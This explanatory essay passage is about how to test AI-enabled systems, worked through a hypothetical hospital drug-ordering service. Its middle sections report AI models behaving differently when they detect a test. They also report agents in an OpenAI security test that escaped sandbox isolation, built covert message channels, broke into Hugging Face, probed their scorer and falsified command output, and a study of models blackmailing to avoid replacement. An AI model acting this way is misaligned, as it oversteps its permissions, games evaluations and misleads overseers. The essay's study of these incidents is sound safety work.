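In the records of ordinary software, no failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. One proposed reason was that few decisions in a program depend on many factors at once. That reason doesn't apply to a neural network, the kind of program behind language models and image recognition, because its behaviour comes from a vast set of learned numbers instead of written decisions.

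NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, nevertheless applies the rule to self-driving cars, suggesting that testing all combinations of five to seven factors can provide high assurance. Its example is a fatal crash that it attributes to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. But someone chose those four after the crash, and another investigator might have added the car's speed or the driver's inattention, so the count depends partly on how people describe the event. NIST also calls testing systems that include neural networks an unsolved problem.

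Some results are encouraging. Among the studies that NIST lists, Klück and colleagues (2023) tested automated driving functions and found every type of fault on their list by covering combinations of three factors, which random testing did not always do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Freeman and colleagues used arrays that cover sequences to rearrange the answer options in multiple-choice questions. They found many weaknesses in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, with relatively few tests.

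To learn how many failures a small test set misses, someone has to run all the combinations. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each typed question in five ways, such as replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Each alteration had four strengths, giving 20 versions of each photograph and 20 of each question, or 400 combinations. They ran all 400 for 1,500 questions on four models.

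They then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly both in their original form and under each of the 40 disturbances alone. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, failed fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined disturbances on these questions. Yet Qwen2.5-VL failed 29% of the questions in at least one combination, and Qwen3-VL failed 26%. On average, the models failed each of these questions in about seven of its 400 combinations, so a small test set can easily miss the failures.

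Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of disturbance on each side as four factors. Covering all pairs of values takes 25 tests, and test sets of this size found 53% and 57% of the affected questions. Starting with the strongest disturbances found 65% and 68% with the same number of tests. A rule that failures need at most six factors doesn't reduce the number of tests, because there are only four factors and covering every combination of them takes all 400 tests.

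Failures also depended on the question. About 20% of the questions failed in two or more combinations, roughly five times the share expected if all questions had the same failure rate. In effect, the question is a fifth factor, with as many values as there are possible requests.

These were small models, and another language model did much of the grading. When Wan and Wang checked 71 of the most doubtful failures themselves, they judged 57 of them valid. The main result therefore still holds for these models, but the percentages may be quite different for a larger model that drafts prescriptions.

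Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, had more success predicting accuracy under small combinations of disturbances. If a model is right on 90% of images after one disturbance, 80% after another and 70% after a third, and the three act independently, it should be right on about 50% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) when all three are present. Because disturbances may not act independently, the researchers trained a second model on tests with one or two disturbances to predict the results with three or four. Across five image and language tasks, its estimates of overall accuracy were off by less than 7%.

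The two studies are compatible because one predicts averages and the other follows individual requests. An average that is accurate to within a few percentage points can help an engineer choose between two cameras, but not find an error that affects one medication order in 100,000.

Wan and Wang also used old test results to choose tests for another model. They ranked the 400 combinations by how often three models had failed on them, then tried the top 25 on a fourth. For both Qwen models, this found 80% of the affected questions, almost as many as a ranking based on the model's own results with other photographs. When the supplier updates the ordering service's model, the hospital's old record no longer applies, but the old version's failures are a good guide to where to test the new one.

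### Coverage of the training data

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech proposed a way to compare machine-learning data sets by the combinations of values they contain (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*). Suppose the hospital's orders include 900 of the 1,056 possible pairs of values, and a model's training data include 810 of those 900. Then 10% of the hospital's pairs are missing from the training data, and testers should probably try those first.

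In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used combinatorial coverage to select images of handwritten digits. This let them choose test sets that were hard for a model and training sets that made it more robust.

In ordinary software, a combination that triggers a fault often does so every time, so testers need to try it only once. But models learn through repetition, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a single example of a combination may not influence a model's behaviour. They measured how often combinations occurred in an open data set, then studied how uneven frequencies affected several classical machine-learning methods. Uneven frequencies sometimes worsened performance and sometimes improved it. The usual measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more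 data did not always remove it.

This was a pilot study, and its methods are easiest to apply to data with named columns, such as patients' weight and kidney function. The hospital has no such table for the text its language model was trained on, and will probably never see that text. It can still measure the coverage of its own tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project with Virginia Tech, is developing tools for this.

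### When a model recognises a test

Even a test with the right combinations can mislead if the model detects signs of a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It threatens external validity in the same way as doctors taking extra care during an announced audit. If the hospital's invented patients all have the surname Test and weigh exactly 70 kilograms, the model may handle their orders differently from those of real patients.

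In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, that the situation might be a test.

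The researchers then altered this reasoning and let the models continue. The models took covert actions more often when the reasoning no longer treated the situation as a test, and less often when it did. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Running more tests makes the measured rate of misbehaviour more precise but doesn't correct this error. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and misbehaves in 0.1% of those and in 5% of the rest. Testers will measure a rate of about 1%, although the rate in ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, is 5%.

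In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so counting such mentions can underestimate how often models recognise tests.

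The bias doesn't always make a model look safer. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test wrote at length about how a program would score them, and their efforts to get around the scoring led to a break-in at another company.

### Tests that reach other people's systems

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run programs or fetch files. A realistic test of an agent requires working tools, which may connect to systems that belong to someone else. If the hospital's model could order stock, a test with an invented patient might lead a wholesaler to send real drugs to the pharmacy.

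OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, but they shared a store of software packages. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), agents left messages for one another in this store and then found a way through it to the internet.

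*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators were from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on parts of Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test.

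There had been warnings. In May, agents in training left notes in the package store and used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents then put so much load on the store that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to pass messages. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. They were near misses that people treated as problems already under control, as happened with the damaged O-rings before *Challenger*.

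Other testers had similar accidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. It also disclosed that a malicious package from one model had run on 15 systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own security tests. Wijk and colleagues cite that report and note that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards.

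The agents at OpenAI together achieved things that one agent probably could not have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A thousand separate tests of one agent would not have revealed this behaviour. Because 700 agents that read the same messages are not independent, they count as closer to one trial than 700 when estimating how often such an attack will happen.

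### Two explanations of the attack

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August. They agree on much of what happened but differ on what the agents were looking for.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | May to July, and earlier training | 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | Records of training and tests, including reasoning from millions of runs | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
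| Purpose of the attack | To find solutions to the tasks | Mainly to learn how the scoring program worked |
| How training produced the behaviour | Training sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised access | Not examined |

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had broken into the target software. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed the answers. But in their reasoning and messages, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face, hoping its records would show how this check worked and how to get around it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

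Some evidence also supports OpenAI's account. On 8 July, before the attack, agents were asking on the message board for material about the tests from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports that they expected to find solutions there. Different agents may have wanted different things, or their aims may have changed during the week. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

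The disagreement affects what to fix. Keeping solutions off Hugging Face might have prevented the attack if the agents were looking for solutions, but it would have made little difference if they were trying to understand the scorer.

Both investigations found that impossible tasks contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked. These two causes are hard to separate because an agent with an impossible task will tend to keep working. An experiment could separate them by giving some agents impossible tasks and little time, and others difficult but solvable tasks and plenty of time.

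Only OpenAI could examine the training. It found cases in which a model received rewards for results it got by cheating or breaking out of its assigned environment. Such behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the model was also becoming more capable during those runs, so the trend alone doesn't prove that the rewards caused the increase. METR has called for independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. It thinks the investigation could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

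The records are less trustworthy than a flight recorder's, because the agents tried to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made a command's output appear different from what it really was. All the cases they found were small trials. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records.

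The outside investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than they could read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. OpenAI also set the dates of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

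### Running a failure again

AI components also make some questions easier to answer. Two copies of a model start out identical, so a tester can give both the same input, change one thing for one of them, and repeat the comparison thousands of times, which nobody can do with two hospitals. Wan and Wang collected 2.6 million responses this way and knew that each difference came from either the disturbance or chance.

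The two engineers who disagreed about the double dose could use the same method. If the hospital had kept the doctor's sentence, the patient data given to the model, and the model's exact version and settings, they could run that order through the model 1,000 times. If the model drafted the cancellation every time, the 3/n rule would put the chance of an omission below 0.3%, and the second engineer would have to look for another explanation. If it left out the cancellation 400 times, they would have good reason to suspect the model. Neither result would show what the pharmacy queue did that day.

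Researchers have used reruns to test whether a model's stated reasons drive its actions. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied simulated situations in which a model blackmails someone to avoid replacement. They had the model rewrite particular sentences of its reasoning many times and measured how its later actions changed. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect, so they probably did not drive the blackmail. Both reports on the Hugging Face incident infer the agents' aims largely from what the agents wrote, so those inferences call for caution. The study also found that inserting sentences written by someone else gives less stable results than letting the model produce its own alternatives, which may be a weakness in experiments that edit a model's reasoning.

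OpenAI ran two tests of this general kind after the incident. In one, it gave a model ExploitGym tasks, along with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use. In preliminary results, the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its level in the research setting. The same model can therefore be far more or less dangerous depending on the system around it. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

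In the other test, OpenAI gave recorded runs from the attack to a program that reviews agents' actions, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The recordings can't show what the agents would have done next if something had stopped them. They had already found new routes after earlier repairs and might have done so again.

Even a simple rerun may not reproduce the original result. Wan and Wang set their models to always choose the most likely token, which should remove chance. When they repeated the failed tests on the original equipment, about 90% failed again. Among similar tests that the models had passed, fewer than 1% failed the second time. Most of the failures therefore came from the inputs, but an investigator who reran one failure once would see the model succeed about one time in ten.

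An agent's surroundings are harder to restore than its input. Investigators could show an agent the old message board, but the other agents would not reply to anything new it wrote. Hugging Face has cut off the attackers' access, and repeating the attack on its real systems would do further harm. Most of the transcripts are also missing some of what the agents did.

The outside investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written about the scorer, but they could not test whether agents with an accurate description of the scoring would have left Hugging Face alone.

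## How should a large AI-enabled system be tested, given these limits?

No single method can show that the hospital's ordering service is safe, but each can provide some evidence. The hospital should start with methods that put no patient at risk, to find as many faults as possible before anyone takes a medicine the service has ordered.

### A claim narrow enough to test

The claim "the service is safe" is too vague to test. The hospital could instead claim that on adult general wards, with a pharmacist approving every order, the service causes no more than one harmful error per 1,000 orders, which is the old method's rate. This claim specifies where the hospital may use the service, which safeguards it needs and what would count as failure.

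Restricting the service's use also reduces the number of conditions. If the restrictions halve the number of values for three of the engineers' 12 factors, the total falls from about 16.8 million to 2.1 million. That is still too many to test, but the hospital can exclude the cases it understands least, such as newborns and chemotherapy, from the service's use.

The claim has to cover more than the language model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components that a system has in use. The hospital should therefore record the model's version and instructions, which databases it can read, and whether it can send an order without a doctor's signature. This record is not evidence that the system is safe. Busy doctors may also forget the limits, so the software itself should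 reject orders from other wards.

### Parts, connections and named factors

The engineers test each part, then each connection between parts. A useful test of a connection checks that information shared by two parts is the same in both at every moment. In the double-dose case, the database listed dalteparin as stopped while the pharmacy queue still listed it as active. The test would expose this mismatch even if nobody had suspected that long queues were dangerous.

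The engineers then run the 26 tests that cover every pair of values, repeating each one because the model's answers vary. They should also test how the service recovers from a breakdown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends disabling part of a system, releasing a controlled backlog of work and counting, among other things, how many actions the system performs twice. On a test copy, the hospital could stop the pharmacy software for an hour, restart it and look for duplicate doses.

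These tests don't show how often the service will make mistakes in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by more than 100 experts, calls the difference between test results and real behaviour the evaluation gap. It explains that many tests don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, that good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and that nobody can anticipate every way a system might fail. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

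### Replaying past orders

Developers can narrow this gap by testing a model on requests that people have already made. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut off past conversations after a user message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at how often the misbehaviour occurred in actual use.

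When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests that used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Replay was less good at estimating the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was in estimating how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

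To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from the period when it was itself in use. A perfect replay would have reproduced the known rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one. The hospital can check its simulation in the same way, by running the current version of the service in it and comparing the results with the operating record. If the simulation doesn't reproduce the errors on record, the hospital can't rely on it to predict the errors of a new version.

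Before its first release, the hospital has no typed orders to replay, but it could use anonymised ones from a hospital that already uses the service. Williams and colleagues tried something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Another hospital's orders would therefore probably give a rougher but useful estimate.

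Replay also makes evaluation awareness less of a problem. A model asked to tell tests from real use classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Replaying the work of a model that uses tools is harder. Its next step depends on what a database or another program returns, and connecting an untested model to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. A third model was used to distinguish the simulated work from the real work. It classified the simulation as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

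A realistic simulation can still omit the conditions that cause an accident. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for customer-service agents that ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed attempts to use tools. Its designers replaced every tool that could change something with a stand-in, so the simulator did not test delays, stored data or side effects. A similar simulator at the hospital would miss the double dose, which depends on a delay.

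Old records also leave out anything people stopped before it reached the system, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes. If pharmacists used to phone doctors about confusing requests before anyone entered them, a replay of the records would contain too few confusing requests.

### Running silently beside current practice

In a silent run, the service drafts orders for today's patients, but nobody acts on the drafts. Doctors place orders as before and also type a sentence for the model. Suppose the service handles 10,000 orders and its draft differs from the doctor's order in 300 of them. At ten minutes each, a pharmacist needs 50 hours to review the differences. The pharmacist shouldn't know which version came from the service, because either could be wrong. Someone should also check a random sample of the orders that matched, since the doctor and the model can make the same mistake.

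A silent run can show how often the drafts are wrong for the hospital's current patients, and whether the simulation was realistic. But it can't show what doctors will do with the drafts. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of the 1,000 pieces of advice that experts reviewed. Doctors at the hospital might correct the model's mistakes, or they might come to trust it and stop checking. A silent run also won't reveal problems in the pharmacy queue, because the drafts never reach it.

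Even a silent copy can disturb the systems around it. *FIRE* (2026) describes how engineers tested changes to a large recommendation service by sending recorded requests to a separate copy, which still used some live services. In one case the requests repeatedly triggered a hidden fault in a shared ranking service and made parts of it restart. Isolated copies of such ranking services crashed more than 200,000 times in 90 days without directly affecting the services that customers used. The hospital should likewise give the silent run its own copy of the patient database.

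### A staged release in numbers

In a staged release, the hospital introduces the service in steps and decides at each step whether to continue. It should choose the wards for each step at random instead of asking for volunteers.

The main stage is a randomised comparison, and its size depends on how small an effect the hospital wants to detect. The number of orders needed in each arm (the group with the service and the group without it) is

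n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the rate the hospital wants to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, so if the rates are equal, the test will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The term in square brackets measures how much the two results vary by chance.

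To detect a doubling from 1 harmful error in 1,000 orders to 2 in 1,000, the hospital needs

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 orders per arm.

At 400,000 orders a year, the hospital would fill both arms in about six weeks. To detect a doubling from 1 in 100,000, it would need about 2.35 million orders per arm, and filling both would take nearly 12 years. For a doubling of any rare error rate, the formula reduces to about 23.5/p₁ orders per arm. However rare the error, the trial has to be large enough for about 70 errors to occur across both arms if the service has doubled the rate.

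These figures assume that orders are independent. If the hospital assigns whole wards, orders from the same ward share staff, habits and types of patient, so each one adds less information. The hospital has to multiply the number of orders by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of orders per ward and ρ, the within-ward correlation, measures how alike orders from the same ward are. With 500 orders per ward and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. The trial then needs about 141,000 orders per arm, from 282 wards in each arm. Running the trial for longer would not make up for having fewer wards. With ten wards per arm, the orders could never be worth more than 10/0.01 = 1,000 independent ones.

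However, a correlation of 0.01 is a pessimistic assumption for errors this rare, because it implies that the standard deviation of the wards' error rates is about three times their average. If the standard deviation were only half the average, the correlation would be 0.00025 and the multiplier would be 1.12. Twenty wards could then complete the trial in about three and a half months, or slightly longer to allow for the small number of wards. The hospital should estimate the correlation from its old records before it decides whether a trial is possible.

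Smaller stages should come before the main comparison, to catch a service much worse than expected. The table gives one possible plan, assuming an old rate of 1 harmful error in 1,000 orders and ignoring differences between wards. The last three columns give the chance that the hospital stops at each stage.

| Orders through the service | Stop if | Service as safe as before | Errors doubled | Errors five times as common |
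|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 or more harmful errors | 2% | 21% | 93% |
| 8,000 | 15 or more harmful errors | 2% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 23,500, with 23,500 under the old method | Significantly more errors than the old method | 2.5% | 80% | Over 99% |

The first stage would probably detect a disastrous failure but miss a doubling in the rate of harm. If the service passed that stage and the hospital then released it everywhere, the hospital would have learned very little about moderate harm.

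### Records and stopping rules

The hospital should fix these limits before the first order. Otherwise, managers who have paid for the service can find a reason not to count the sixth error. Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If the hospital tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of a trial, it has about a 14% chance of finding one when none exists. Statisticians can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each check, but only if they know in advance how many checks there will be.

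Some events should pause the release regardless of the statistics, such as a double dose that reaches a patient, whose cause investigators may be able to find from that single case. The hospital also has to decide who can stop the service, and that person should have practised returning a ward to the old method. When a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's security test in June 2026, the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A rule agreed beforehand would make such a decision depend less on who is on duty.

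For every order, the hospital should keep everything it needs to rerun the model, along with the model's draft, the signed order and the time of each later step. The times would show how long a cancellation waited in the queue.

Counting near misses can make a trial much shorter. Suppose patients receive a double dose in 1 of every 100,000 orders, but staff catch a double dose before it is given in 1 of every 1,000. The hospital could detect a doubling of the caught errors with 23,500 orders per arm, whereas detecting a doubling of the errors that reach patients would take 2.35 million. This is useful only if the errors that staff catch have the same causes as the ones they miss, and if both groups of wards report caught errors equally carefully. Staff who are nervous about new software may report more of its mistakes.

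### When the model changes

A new version of the language model requires a new case for release, though some of the old evidence still applies. If the pharmacy software blocks a second blood thinner, tests of that block remain valid as long as nobody changes the software. Measurements of how often the old model misread a sentence do not apply to the new one.

Recent engineering papers describe ways to automate part of this work. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) proposes an acceptance test that compares each candidate with earlier releases, followed by separate monitoring of each release in use. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay that gives a new model the same tool results as the old one, to check whether it reaches the same conclusion. Its example uses 50 past cases. If no conclusion changed, the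 3/n rule would show only that fewer than about 6% of similar cases change. The replay also has no recorded result to supply if the new model queries a laboratory value that the old one did not.

Frequent updates limit what the hospital can learn about each version. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version handles only 100,000 orders. Even a clean record over that many orders would rule out only error rates above 1 in 33,000. The six-week comparison would also take up half of each version's time in use. The hospital could ask the supplier to keep one version available for at least a year, but it would then have to wait longer for improvements.

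### Scale, rare disasters and the first patients

Stages with few users can miss faults that appear only when everyone uses the service. Suppose the pharmacy can process 60 orders an hour and receives 50 at the busiest time, in equal numbers from 20 wards. The service makes ordering easier, so each ward that uses it sends 30% more orders in that hour. With two wards using it, the pharmacy receives 51.5 orders an hour, which it can handle. With all 20, it receives 65, and the queue grows by five orders an hour. The queue would not start to grow steadily until about 14 wards used the service.

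Comparing the two groups of wards would not reveal this problem, because they share the pharmacy and would both suffer from the longer queue. But engineers can detect the risk in the early stages if they measure the pharmacy's workload as well as errors. They can see that two wards added 1.5 orders an hour and calculate that 20 would add 15. They can then add orders to a test copy of the queue at that rate. This works only for shared resources that somebody has thought to measure.

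A rare fatal error may not appear in any of the three stages, which together send 33,500 orders through the service. If such an error occurs once in 100,000 orders, there is only a 28% chance that even one will happen during the release. Making the stages larger raises that chance only slowly, so protection against such errors has to come mainly from design, such as a block on releasing a second blood thinner.

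The first patients also bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. If the service doubles the error rate and no stage ends early, these stages cause about 34 extra harmful errors. An immediate release to the whole hospital would cause about 400 in a year, but the lower total does not help the patients harmed in the early stages. Choosing wards by lot at least keeps the hospital from always trying new software on the same patients. Extra pharmacists can protect patients in the early stages, but they also make the service look safer than it will be after they leave. The hospital should count the errors these pharmacists catch and withdraw the pharmacists gradually.

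### Gall's rule

John Gall, an American paediatrician, made a well-known argument for growing a system in steps. He claimed in *Systemantics* (1975) that every complex system that works has grown out of a simple one that worked. He added that no amount of repair will get a complex system designed from scratch to work, so its builders have to start again with something simple.

Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* gives a weaker form of the rule. It warns that a small, safe system may develop unexpected properties as it grows, so people should enlarge it cautiously. But it says this approach is still more likely to produce a safe system than building a large one from scratch.

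Gall based his rule on experience and anecdotes, in a book that is partly a joke. Testing it would require a list of systems built each way, including forgotten failures. Almost every working system has some simpler ancestor, so successes are easy to find. There are also failures, such as the Therac-25 and Ariane 5, whose designers trusted software that had worked under different conditions. The rule is a reasonable argument for starting with a few wards, but it doesn't justify skipping any tests when the hospital expands to others.

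### What European law requires

If the hospital were in the European Union, the AI Act would govern parts of this sequence. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems classed as high-risk, which can include medical software that needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several of the relevant rules and dates.

| Date | What applies |
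|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The new provisions on real-world testing apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
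| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The dates when the Omnibus and its testing provisions took effect come from two Digital Policy Alert pages, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements* and *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

The amended AI Act exempts most research and laboratory testing done before a product goes on the market, but has separate rules for testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 60 allows a company to test a high-risk system on real cases before selling it. The Digital Omnibus extended this article to regulated products such as medical devices, and it allows member states to set up similar schemes for some other products, including vehicles and machinery.

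The company must submit a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. Participants must normally give informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The test may last only as long as necessary, and at most six months unless the company extends it, according to the text published by activemind.legal.

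Within that six-month limit, the hospital handles 200,000 orders, or 100,000 per arm. A test of that size could detect a doubling of errors that used to occur at least once in about 4,300 orders, but not a doubling of much rarer errors. Evidence about those has to come from several hospitals' combined data or from use after release.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Post-Market Monitoring by Providers…*, Article 72 therefore requires companies to keep collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other devices and software, which for the ordering service would include the pharmacy queue. Neither text specifies how many cases are enough or what error rate is acceptable.

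The high-risk duties leave a significant gap for older systems. If a system is already in use when the duties begin, they apply only after a significant change to its design, apart from the 2030 deadline for public authorities. A hospital that installs its service before August 2028 may therefore have to work out whether a new language model counts as such a change. For testing purposes, the hospital should treat it as one.

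### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The hospital's case might claim that no patient will receive two blood thinners after a switch. The smaller claims would be that the pharmacy software blocks the second drug, that staff can't bypass the block without a second signature, and that the block still works when the queue is full. The evidence would be an inspection of the code, a test with a full queue and a log of blocked orders.

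This format makes gaps easier to find. A critic can ask what happens if a nurse takes the drug from a cupboard on the ward, and the hospital must either answer or narrow its claim. NHS standards in England already require a clinical safety case from the makers of health software and from the organisations that install it.

A safety case can also make weak evidence look orderly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the hazard, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't. The hospital should pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in the safety case.

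AI developers have begun to use safety cases too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' safety frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, these frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk, so a company making a safety case decides for itself what counts as safe enough. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their frameworks.

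### Proof first, or learning from use

Some researchers want much stronger evidence before release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI build a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, state which outcomes are unacceptable, and prove an upper limit on the probability of those outcomes. Such a proof would cover conditions nobody has tested, which no operating record can do. Parnas's objection to missile defence rested on a similar demand.

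Others think that much of the necessary evidence can come only from use. OpenAI argued in 2023 that laboratory research can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so learning from real use is a critical part of making AI safer. Airliners support part of this view, because they proved far more reliable than testing beforehand could have shown. But they passed extensive tests before carrying passengers, and official accident investigators independent of the makers publish their findings.

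The two approaches suit different parts of the ordering service. The rule that blocks a second blood thinner is a small piece of ordinary software, and engineers may be able to prove that it works. Nobody can currently prove that the language model interprets a doctor's sentence correctly, partly because nobody can define exactly what every sentence means. A proof about the whole service would also depend on a model of the hospital. If that model left out the pharmacy queue, the proof would rule out double doses that could still happen in practice.

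Waiting is also risky. At 1 harmful error in 1,000 orders, the old method harms about 400 patients a year, and nobody proved it safe either. If the new service would either halve that number or double it, releasing it everywhere at once would prevent 200 harmful errors in the first year or add 400. That would be worthwhile only if halving were at least twice as likely as doubling.

The staged plan would take about three months if it covered two wards in the first stage, five in the second and all 20 in the third. If the service doubled errors, the hospital would probably stop it early, and the expected number of extra errors in the first year would be about 36. If the service halved errors, the hospital would still prevent about 165. On these figures, which ignore differences between wards, trying the service in stages would reduce expected harm even if it were four times as likely to double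 errors as to halve them.

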